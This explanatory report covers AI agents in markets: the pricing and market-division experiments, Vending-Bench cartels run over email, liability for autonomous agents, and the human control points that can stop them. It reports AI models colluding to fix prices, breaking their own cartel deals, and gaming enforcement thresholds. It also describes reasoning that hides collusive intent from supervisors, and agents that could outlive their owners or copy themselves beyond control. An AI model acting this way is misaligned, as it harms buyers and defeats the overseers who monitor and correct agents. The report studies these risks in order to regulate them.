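| Five such agents | 3% |
| One long-run and one short-run agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One agent against a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |

The surprising jump to 36% with three sellers may occur because the competitive price usually falls when a seller joins, which leaves more room for prices to rise above it. In Lee's market, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four.

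The two studies had different results for markets with four sellers. Collusion was already weakening at that number in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, while Lee's Claude and Gemini agents still captured most of the monopoly profit. The markets and models differed, so neither result supports a rule that four or five AI sellers are enough to keep prices competitive.

Even the same kind of model can keep prices high or let them fall, depending on how its owner sets it up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in an especially competitive market, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose one price every round could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of their own profits, and chose a range of prices and how often to charge each one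 every 25 rounds. When these agents competed with one another, prices fell towards the competitive level. An owner might well choose the second setup anyway, because it uses the model much less often.

### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, two firms run by OpenAI models each made the same two products and chose how much of each to produce. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with a different product being cheaper for each firm. The models could not communicate, but each soon specialised in the product its firm could make more cheaply. Typically, the cheaper producer of a product made about 80 units of it and the other firm made about 5.

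Buyers might not have lost by this apparent agreement to divide the market. In the market that Lin and colleagues used, the price was $100 minus half of total output. Ordinary competition would have led the firms to make about 47 and 27 units, for a price of $63.33. At 80 and 5 units, the price is only $57.50. But buyers are left with only one serious supplier of each product, which could later produce less and charge more.

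Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used the same kind of market to test whether rules could stop the division. They ran two-firm markets with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each agent saw the last 30 rounds and kept notes, but had no direct way to contact its rival. There were 90 runs under each of three conditions:

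- With no rules, the agents simply tried to maximise profit.
- With a written ban, their instructions also contained a text forbidding collusion and market division, with no penalty for breaking it.
- With enforced rules, a separate program checked each round's public figures for signs of coordination, such as one firm dominating a product, and a second program imposed penalties.

The penalties started with a warning, followed by fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and then suspension from the market. A firm that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced its penalties. Each round, the agents received a notice of their current standing.

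In theory, collusion stops being profitable when the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least the extra profit from colluding. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra $100 per round and the program catches the firm a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least $400.

The researchers graded each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe). They based the grade on how much one firm dominated each product and how much each firm specialised, compared with ordinary competition.

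| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforced rules lowered the average tier for all six pairs of agents. The written ban had no consistent effect. It lowered the average tier for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini did respond to instructions against collusion when setting prices. Written instructions may therefore work in some markets, but relying on them without testing would be unwise.

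The tiers do not measure prices, so these results show more about market division than about harm to buyers. The 80–5 split in Lin and colleagues' experiment would fall in tier 4, even though the price was below the competitive level. The enforcement program also checked for much the same patterns that the tiers measure, so agents could have improved their grade by learning to avoid its thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this kind of gaming.

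The agents also broke the rules often. The program issued 427 fines, almost five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Those fines may partly explain the lower profits.

### Cartels by email

In the experiments described so far, the agents had no way to make an agreement. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another, and some have formed explicit cartels. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed one to fix prices.

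Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in five arena games. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. In 24 other business simulations, 12 with each Claude model, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 and Opus 4.8 in 4. That gap is suggestive but not conclusive, since one at least that large would occur about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. Fable 5 also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then proposed it in the same run.

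Some of these cartels collapsed immediately. In a July test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026) recounts that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and, when the others agreed, cut its own price to $2.14. Opus sold no water the next day, according to Сизов (2026). When Opus matched the $2.14, Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement, but the management never intervened.

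Newer models have colluded less. Andon Labs reported in September that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, but that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either. However, the three newer models played only four games together, and a model that colluded in half of its games would still have about a 6% chance of not colluding in any of the four.

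### How much do the test markets resemble real ones?

The agents' instructions may explain some of the misconduct. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's work for Anthropic, describes an arena test whose instructions threatened to shut down agents that made too little money. Gentler instructions might lead to fewer cartels, but an agent-run fund that closes its least profitable shops makes the same threat.

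The pricing experiments are also very simple. They have a handful of sellers, each with one or two products, and there are no shocks to costs or demand. In a real market, a rival may cut its price because its hosting got cheaper, and an agent that retaliates will start a price war by mistake. The agents in these experiments also didn't own stakes in one another, so the results are evidence about tacit and explicit collusion, not about funding links.

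Some evidence comes from a real market, German petrol stations, where older pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose in places with two competing stations if both adopted the software, but not if only one did. They had to infer which stations had adopted it from changes in how the stations set prices.

New competitors are probably the strongest check on high prices. Suppose the two shops in the output example own each other so fully that they act as a monopoly, with a margin of $60. If an independent third shop enters, the margin falls to $40. The newcomer sells 40 units and earns $1,600, while the older shops each sell 20 units and earn $800. Anyone can copy a working agent, so starting an agent-run shop is cheap, and a high margin should attract entrants quickly.

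That protection depends on the newcomer staying independent. The three shops earn $3,200 in total when the third competes, but could earn $3,600 if all three acted together. A fund that owns the first two therefore has a reason to buy the third, or to finance its launch in exchange for control. Entry would restrain prices much less if most of the money for new shops came from funds that owned the existing ones.

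### What competition law can reach without an agreement

Competition law deals most strictly with agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, but in 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". EU law also covers "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination that still requires some contact between the firms.

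If real companies had agreed on the $2.15 price floor, it would be an easy antitrust case, even though Sol broke the agreement at once. Using software to fix prices doesn't protect the people involved. In 2015 a seller of posters on Amazon pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with rivals, who had set their pricing programs to carry out the agreement. The US Federal Trade Commission has also acted against companies that only invited a rival to collude, and Fable 5's proposals to an agent that refused could count as such invitations.

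The law is harder to apply to rivals that share a supplier. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose rent-recommendation software used private data from landlords to advise their competitors. The settlement the department proposed in November 2025 restricted the use of such data. But that same year, in a case about Las Vegas hotels, a federal appeals court held that competitors do not restrain trade merely by each buying the same pricing software. Two shops that independently choose the same foundation model seem to be in a similar position to the hotels.

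In Europe, a message from a shared platform can be enough to implicate companies in collusion. In the Eturas case, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system told travel agencies that it was capping their online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it. If an AI agent reads such a message and its owner never sees it, a court would have to decide whether the owner knew.

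Funding links fall under a different part of the law, which can apply even when the organisations have no agreement with each other. Section 7 of the US Clayton Act forbids buying shares or assets if doing so may substantially lessen competition. It can apply to minority stakes, and in 1957 the Supreme Court used it against the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors and sold it paint and fabrics. The act exempts shares bought solely as an investment and not used to reduce competition, so the outcome would depend largely on how a fund's agent used its votes and its influence over the shops.

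Texas and other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024, partly under Section 7. They alleged that the three had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. A federal judge let most of the claims go ahead in August 2025.

EU merger control is narrower because it generally applies only when a buyer gains control of a company, so a fund could buy 20% stakes in many rivals without triggering it. Tokens might fall outside both systems if they carry no votes and no claim on the business, though US authorities could argue they are assets.

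If one fund wholly owns two shops, US courts treat them as a single business that cannot conspire with itself, so the shops may set their prices together. The authorities' main chance to object is when the fund buys the second shop. If the fund's agent started both shops, there may be no purchase to object to.

A few authorities can change how a market works even when no firm has broken the law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order remedies, including the sale of a business, without proving that anyone colluded.

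### What an investigator could look for

Messages between agents are the most direct evidence of collusion, and so far agents have been frank in them. Their private reasoning can also provide evidence. Andon Labs describes a case in which Fable 5 reasoned that a deal was "technically collusion, which is risky", and then went ahead with it. But agents might learn to hide messages in ordinary-looking text or in prices.

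An innocent explanation in an agent's reasoning is weak evidence that the agent isn't colluding. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared what nine language models wrote with how they set prices in markets of two and three sellers. The most collusive model accurately stated its intent to cooperate but did not accurately describe how it reached its prices. The model that described its reasoning most accurately also kept prices above the competitive level. Supervisors who read only the reasoning could therefore miss collusion, so they need to examine prices too.

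They would also need to know how the owner had set up the agent. Bichler and colleagues conclude that checking the model and its instructions is not enough, because the outcome also depends on details such as whether the agent sees its rivals' past prices. Ownership records matter too, since two shops may avoid undercutting each other because each owns part of the other.

Unlike people who study human cartels, investigators can run an agent again. They could give a copy the same price history with a rival's price cut added, repeat the test a hundred times, and see whether the copy retaliates and then returns to a high price. They would need the same version of the model, its instructions and its notes, which the owner or the model provider may have deleted. A lack of retaliation would not clear the agent. Gemini was the model that had pushed prices up in Lee's mixed markets, but once prices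 had settled, it responded to a new undercut only about one time in five.

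## Who is answerable when no person controls the network?

When an AI agent causes harm, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible, because the agent is not a legal person. Michalski explains in *How to Sue a Robot* (2018) that robots are property, so an injured person has to sue somebody else. An AI agent also isn't an "agent" in the legal sense, because agency law requires both the principal and the agent to be persons, as Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*.

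The simplest example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

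Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's answer was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been negligent, and that relying on the answer was reasonable and cost Moffatt money. Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected it because the chatbot was just part of the website. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

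The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and many of an agent's mistakes are harder to foresee than a wrong answer about company policy. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that responsibility for a human agent or a machine usually depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the defendant took. A company could therefore argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system have not been able to escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

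Contracts are simpler. A United Nations model law makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was not acting as intended. If the shop's agent ordered $10,000 of data by mistake, the shop would normally have to pay.

An injured customer might also sue the company that trained the model. Qu and colleagues mention that a Florida judge in 2025 let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The developer knows more about the model's flaws, but the business using it knows more about what could go wrong in practice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* therefore proposes keeping regulated users primarily responsible, while taking account of what each supplier knew and could have prevented.

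### When nobody knows who runs the agent

Suppose the shop has no registered company and its owner is known only by a wallet address. A defrauded customer can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the host or a cryptocurrency exchange to hand over its records. The customer then has to prove that the person named in the records controlled the agent.

Courts have acted before knowing a defendant's name. In 2022, after hackers stole about $8 million from the exchange LCX, a New York court let LCX notify them by sending their wallet a token with a link to the court papers. It also ordered the consortium then behind USDC to block an address holding about $1.3 million, a remedy that works only if somebody can freeze the money.

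The host, the model provider and the payment company are easier to find but harder to hold liable. The customer would generally have to show that these companies knew about the fraud and assisted it, or broke a duty of their own. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled that Twitter's provision of ordinary services to the organisation behind a terrorist attack was not enough to make it liable for the attack.

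*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) explains that most US states sell anonymous entities, so a state often cannot tell who controls a company it has created. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their real owners to the federal government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

### When the owners are token holders

Courts have been willing to treat DAOs as groups of people. The Ooki DAO ran software for trading with borrowed money. Its founders had handed the software from their company to token holders in 2021, hoping to put the business beyond regulators' reach, according to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. The founders settled for $250,000, and the CFTC sued the DAO itself in September 2022.

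A federal judge let the CFTC deliver the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post on its forum. The judge also held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people who share a purpose but have not formed a company. Nobody defended the case, so the DAO lost by default. In June 2023 the court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website to close. The default made the case a poor test of the CFTC's broadest claim, that token holders who voted were personally liable as members.

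The Lido ruling went further towards making individual investors answerable. Lido is a service that pools customers' ether to earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum. A man who had lost money on its tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities. In November 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the argument that Lido was a general partnership, which can arise without paperwork when people run a business together for profit. The judge let the claims proceed against Paradigm, Dragonfly and Andreessen Horowitz (the firm whose name ai16z parodied) because they had allegedly taken part in running Lido, but dismissed those against Robot Ventures because the complaint included too little about its involvement. The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so the plaintiff still had to prove his allegations.

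Partnership is dangerous for investors because each partner can owe the whole debt. If a DAO with a $1 million treasury loses a $10 million case, a partner with 1% of the tokens might have to pay the remaining $9 million and then try to get the other partners to repay their portions.

This matters for cross-holdings. Suppose the shop's agent buys $2,000 of a fund's tokens and starts voting on the fund's investments. Shareholders in a company can normally lose only what they paid, but if a court treated the fund as a partnership, the shop could owe far more than $2,000. The agent could reduce this risk by never voting, but the fund would have one fewer owner watching it. Registering the fund in a form with limited liability is a better solution. Wyoming, for example, has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021.

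### When the money came from another agent

Suppose the fund's agent spends $5,000 to start a new shop, and the shop cheats its customers. If the shop is a properly formed company, the fund normally loses only its $5,000. To recover money from the fund's treasury, the customers would have to prove that the fund had abused the company form or taken part in the fraud. If the fund's agent wrote the shop's instructions, those instructions could be the best evidence.

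A new agent with only a wallet has no company to shield its funder from liability. US partnership law generally presumes that someone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner, with exceptions such as loan repayments and wages. The "taxation" model, in which an agent's offspring send part of their surplus to a wallet shared with the developer, might therefore make the developer liable. If the offspring keep everything they earn, customers would probably have to prove that the developer was careless in releasing the parent agent.

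Anyone trying to assign responsibility would have to find out which agent acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks an assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the one that approved the change identified itself by a version number that nobody recognises. The homeowner is easy to find, but it is hard to show who could have prevented the intrusion.

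### When a pooled fund has to register

Investors in an agent-run fund may have a simpler claim, because securities law can make a seller liable without proof of fraud or carelessness. In the United States, an investment is generally a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied this test to The DAO, the 2016 venture fund, in a report of July 2017. The SEC found that token holders' votes gave them little real control, because the founders and the volunteers who screened proposals had too much influence and the holders were too scattered and anonymous to act together. It concluded that the tokens were securities but brought no case. The SEC also stressed that automating a fund with code does not take it outside securities law.

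An AI fund's promoters might argue that its profits come from a machine rather than from "the efforts of others". That argument seems weak while people still promote the fund, choose its model and fix its software, as the developers of ai16z did. It would be stronger for a fund that nobody had maintained for years. US regulators have become more lenient towards tokens since early 2025, when the SEC began dropping cases against cryptocurrency companies.

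Suppose an investor bought $1,000 of unregistered fund tokens that are now worth $70. If the tokens were securities and no exemption applied, the investor could return them and demand the $1,000 back with interest, usually within a year of the violation. The defendant has to be someone who sold the tokens or solicited the purchase, so an investor who bought from a stranger on an exchange may have no good claim of this kind.

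The fund may also need to register as an investment company. One US test is whether securities make up more than 40% of its assets, leaving out cash and government bonds. An ordinary business can exceed that limit by accident. If the invoicing shop has $10,000 in cash, software worth $20,000 and $20,000 of the fund's tokens, the tokens make up half of the $40,000 that counts. If the tokens are securities, the shop needs an exemption. One exemption covers companies that have no more than 100 owners and do not sell their securities to the public, but a shop that had sold its own securities to thousands of people could not use it.

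EU law covers funds that raise money from several investors and invest it for them under a defined policy. The manager of such a fund must be a legal person, so an AI cannot be the manager, though a licensed manager can use an AI. A truly ownerless fund would have nobody to apply for the licence.

### A company with no members

An AI might get many of the legal powers of a person by controlling a company that has no owners. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed using the limited liability company (LLC), a US business form whose owners, called members, can arrange its management largely as they like. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the steps:

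1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does what a program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and any equipment it needs to the company.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves no members.

The company could still own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* explains that the same route does not work for an ordinary US corporation, because corporate managers must be human.

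The fourth step is the controversial one. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model act under which a company dissolves after 90 days without members. But Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, points out that the operating agreement can change or remove this limit. In New York the limit is 180 days unless the agreement sets another period.

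Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that an LLC cannot exist permanently without members. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so on Scherer's reading a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Scherer also expects courts to reject a permanently ownerless company as an absurd result that legislators never intended. Bayern replies that a general definition cannot override specific rules that allow a company to exist without members. By the time anyone objects, a software-run company might have owned a house for months or made millions of sales, and undoing those deals could hurt innocent people.

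Bayern has the better argument about temporary gaps in membership, which the laws plainly allow. It is less clear that a court would accept a permanent gap, since an obvious purpose of allowing gaps is to give someone time to find a new member. No court appears to have decided the question.

Bayern also describes ways around the problem. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then resign from both. Each LLC would still have a member, but no human would own either. Delaware, like other states, stops a corporation from voting its own shares through a company it controls, but LLC laws generally lack such a rule. Or the founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to vote against every change.

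LoPucki accepts that algorithms can control companies and considers this dangerous. He argues that companies run by algorithms, or "algorithmic entities", would do best in crime because they are harder to catch than people and impossible to punish. A company would also give the algorithm a respectable identity, so people would trade with it without knowing it was an algorithm. Governments would struggle to stop this because companies can easily move to another state or country, and states compete for their registration fees.

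A defrauded customer might still prefer a memberless company to an anonymous wallet. The company has a name, a registered address and perhaps a bank account, and if its software doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the customer wins by default. But if the account is empty, the customer has no owner to pursue. The customer could sue the founder, but would have to show that the founder should have foreseen the harm when setting up the company. LoPucki's concern is strongest when the company's real controller is secret, which is already a problem with companies run by people.

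### Agents that outlive their owners

Two scholars writing for Technical.ly point out that a company can also become ownerless by accident, for example if all the partners in an LLC die. A blockchain doesn't show whether a wallet's owner is still alive.

Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, call agents that have lost their principals "feralized", by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild. An agent loses its principal when its owner dies or loses the keys, or when a DAO's members stop taking part. At first it behaves as before. Then market pressures favour whatever behaviour keeps it solvent, and nobody is there to notice or correct a change. An agent that runs out of money stops, but it resumes when somebody sends it more, possibly decades later.

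Animals are a useful comparison because the law has long had to decide who answers for them. Owners answer for domestic animals, but usually nobody answers for wild ones. Laws against abandoning pets help to keep the two groups separate, and a similar law could require an agent's owner to shut it down or pass it on. Traditionally, whoever captures a wild animal owns it, so Hu and Fangting suggest that people might compete to capture ownerless agents. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a related principle, under which abandoned property can pass to a new owner if nobody can trace the original one. Capture would give an agent an owner from then on, but it would not compensate people the agent had already harmed.

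Under ordinary inheritance law, a dead owner's estate can be liable for what the owner did while alive. Someone the agent harmed after the death could argue that the owner was careless to leave it running. They would have to prove this before the estate's deadline for claims, which can be only months. An executor or heir who took control of the agent and let it continue would be easier to sue. An executor or heir who never had the keys could probably do nothing about the agent, so would be hard to blame.

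Hu and Fangting wrote an imaginary Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They looked for ways to defeat it, with language models playing both sides. Attackers could steal an agent by forging evidence that its living owner had died. Automatic transfer on death would give the heir a reason to have the owner killed. In their last scenario, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for an invented human, names that human as its heir and so inherits itself. This is a thought experiment, not evidence of what agents do, but it shows a weakness in any rule that only requires a human name on a form.

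Some people may want an agent to outlive them. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes a system in which an agent carries out a person's will after death, using money set aside for it, and no relative or court can override it. The authors' website only lets people draft and simulate such wills. If someone built a working version, a person injured by the agent would have a stronger claim against the estate than if the agent had outlived its owner by accident, because the owner had deliberately removed every means of stopping it.

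Acting against the software itself may also be difficult. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not impose sanctions on the unchangeable smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The sanctions law covered property, and the court held that nobody could own these contracts. Money in an abandoned agent's wallet is still property, though, so a court could award it to someone.

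### Harm that no single agent caused

All of these claims need a defendant who did something wrong. Suppose forty agent-run organisations form a circle in which each buys tokens from the next. Every purchase is legal and every set of accounts is accurate. When the tokens fall in value, outside investors lose $5 million, although no single organisation's purchase would have caused the loss.

An investor who sued for negligence would have to prove that a particular organisation had a duty to prevent the loss and caused it by failing in that duty. Proving this would be difficult even with complete records, and courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties had no prior relationship.

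Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement to identify who caused an injury. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, although she could not tell which company's product had harmed her. Each maker could have to pay damages in proportion to its market share. But the companies had all allegedly sold the same dangerous drug, whereas none of the forty organisations had done anything wrong.

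The investors' best chance would be to find someone who breached a specific duty, such as a manager who overstated a fund's value or a promoter who hid the circle. If there is no such person, a lawsuit is the wrong remedy. A government could instead have a regulator look for circles, or make every organisation in the network pay into a compensation fund, much as banks pay for deposit insurance.

### Should an AI answer for itself?

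One proposal is to give AI systems a limited legal status, so that claimants can sue them. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", but EU law has not adopted the idea. The argument for legal status need not depend on whether AI is conscious, since companies are legal persons mainly because that makes them convenient to trade with and sue.

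Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AIs would run and identifiable humans would have to own. Its official actions would need a unique digital certificate, so that others could trace a contract or payment to the company and its owners. The owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. For other harm, a court could take the A-corp's assets. The AIs running it would need those assets to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid causing harm.

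Financial penalties deter AI-controlled companies only if the AIs respond to them. The *Institutional AI* experiment provides some evidence that they do, since fines reduced market division, though the agents still broke the rules often. The company must also have enough money to lose. If a company can make $10,000 from a fraud, has a 20% chance of being caught, and would then hold $30,000 including the proceeds, losing everything would cost it $6,000 on average, so the fraud still pays. If it also had to post a $30,000 bond, the average loss would be $12,000, which is more than the fraud would earn.

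Qu and colleagues also suggest insurance or a bond, but they warn that people could use an AI's legal status as a shield. A developer could give an agent $500 and a risky strategy, take most of the profits and leave victims to sue the agent. They would therefore let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds and also hold liable the people who materially enabled its deployment or benefited from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. This is the most convincing proposal because victims would not have to choose between suing an agent with little money and suing a developer who blames the software. A legislature would still need to define "benefited" narrowly enough to exclude, for example, a customer who bought a cheap invoice program.

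D'Souza (2026), founder of the AI company Boardy, argues in *Principals* that AIs should become principals, with their own money and reputation at stake, because people will never fully trust an agent that has nothing to lose. But somebody has to provide that money, and if that person can then disclaim responsibility for the agent, the result is the shield that Qu and colleagues describe. *From wallet to company*, an essay by the vendor EigenCloud, goes further and argues that an agent can in effect own a business by controlling its accounts, code and web address. A court could still award the web address to someone else.

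Strict liability would avoid the question of AI's legal status. The business that deployed an agent would pay for the harm the agent caused, even if the business had been careful. Victims would not have to explain how the model went wrong, and businesses would have a reason to use agents only where the benefits exceeded the risks. But small firms might avoid useful agents, and the rule would not help victims if the deployer was anonymous, dead or broke.

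The EU has adopted a narrower version. From 9 December 2026, its new rules on defective products cover software, including AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can presume the defect or its link to the harm when the technology is too complex to explain. The rules cover injury, damage to personal property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so they would not help someone who lost money in an agent-run fund.

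Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its courts and agencies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. These laws prevent a developer from claiming that an AI is the proper defendant. They do not clearly stop software from running an LLC, because the company is the legal person.

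A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would address this gap by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager, and by making the people behind them responsible for harm. The bill might not cover Bayern's company, whose operating agreement requires it to follow a program but doesn't appoint the program to any position. A founder could also register the company in another state, since US states generally leave a company's internal management to the law of the state where it was formed.

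## What could keep such a network under human control?

An AI-controlled organisation depends on companies that people still run. The invoicing shop's agent needs a foundation model, a server, a way to pay and be paid, and a web address where customers can find it. Each company that provides one of these services can interrupt the shop, but no single company can stop the whole network.

| Company | What it can stop | What it can't reach |
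|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The agent's planning, if the model runs on the provider's servers | The agent's money, and agents that use downloaded models |
| Hosting company | The agent's program | The agent's money, and copies with other hosts |
| Bank or stablecoin issuer | Payments from an account or address | The program, and money held in other forms |
| Exchange | Sales of tokens for ordinary currency | Transfers directly between wallets |
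| Domain registrar | The website that customers use | The program and the money |

Which company to call depends on the harm. If the agent is sending fraudulent invoices, the host can stop it by switching off the server. If the agent holds stolen money, someone needs to freeze the money first. The GENIUS Act, a US law enacted in July 2025, will help by requiring stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order. It takes effect by January 2027 at the latest.

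Bitcoin and ether have no issuer to receive such an order. The people who run a blockchain's computers can sometimes act together instead, as Ethereum's did after the theft from The DAO. In May 2025, the operators of the Sui blockchain froze about $160 million of the roughly $220 million that an attacker had taken from an exchange. Operators are unlikely to act together like this over a $5,000 fraud.

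Stopping a whole network is harder than stopping one organisation. Forty organisations might use a dozen hosting companies in a dozen countries, and each company sees only its own customers. A model provider could stop many of the organisations at once by cutting off a popular model, but that would also stop thousands of agents that had done nothing wrong.

Agents that start copies of themselves are also harder to control. A group of them dies out if each copy starts fewer than one other on average before people remove it, so control depends heavily on how quickly hosts respond to complaints.

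### Are "unstoppable" agents possible?

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* is a survey by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of university and industry researchers. It rejects the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, but its summary warns that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency could create "unstoppable autonomous agents or rogue smart contracts".

The two statements are compatible. A wallet removes the need for the bank in the table above, but not for the other companies. The warning is about a combination of technologies in which no single company controls any essential part.

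Some of those parts already exist. The survey notes that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, and a smart contract with no pause function runs for as long as its blockchain does. But a large foundation model needs far more computing power than a blockchain provides, so the agent's planning has to happen on machines that somebody owns. For now, some smart contracts are closer to being unstoppable than AI agents are. That could change if very capable models become small enough to run on ordinary computers, since model providers and large hosts would then have less power over them. The IC3 researchers leave open which of these threats are realistic and which defences would work.

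### Knowing who owns what

A public register could list every agent that is allowed to spend money, along with its owner, its foundation model and its stakes in other organisations. This would help reveal circles of cross-holdings and firms that unknowingly depend on the same model, neither of which can be seen in a single set of accounts.

Finance has a partial precedent. After the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out which firms were exposed to which parts of it. The G20 governments then backed a worldwide system of company identifiers, which can also record a company's parent companies. An identifier usually costs less than $100 a year.

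Evasion is therefore a bigger obstacle than cost, because fraudsters will lie or not register, and no government can inspect every wallet. The companies that agents depend on would have to do most of the enforcement, for example by refusing large payments from unregistered agents. Owners would lose some privacy, and people without the right papers could no longer launch agents freely, a freedom that draws some people to blockchains. Registrations would also need regular renewal. If an owner had to confirm every year that she was still in charge, her agent would lose access to payments within months of her death instead of running for decades.

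A register would make it possible to limit cross-holdings. When banks hold stakes in each other, as the shop and the fund do, international rules already make them deduct those stakes from their capital. US law generally stops an investment fund from owning more than 3% of another fund's voting shares, and South Korea banned new circular shareholdings within its largest business groups in 2014.

Such limits have a drawback, because cross-holdings also absorb small losses. If the three organisations in the earlier ring owned 5% of one another instead of 30%, the shop's $60,000 loss would cause only the shop to fail. But the shop would fail after a loss of about $14,700 instead of $19,500.

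Marketplaces could address self-dealing themselves. If they knew which wallets belonged together, they could exclude payments between those wallets from an agent's public record. Much of the x402 traffic that Ling and colleagues traced would then not count toward such records.

### Limiting what one agent can spend

A spending cap limits the damage from a mistake or a theft. It works best when a bank or a smart contract enforces it. The IC3 researchers argue that safeguards built into a model will be inadequate as agents gain access to more systems. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

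A spending cap on each agent does little to limit losses when many agents fail at once. If 50,000 agents can each spend $200 a day, a fault in their shared model could still cost $10 million in a day. Payment companies would need a second limit on the total that agents using the same model can spend, which they could apply only if they knew which model each agent used.

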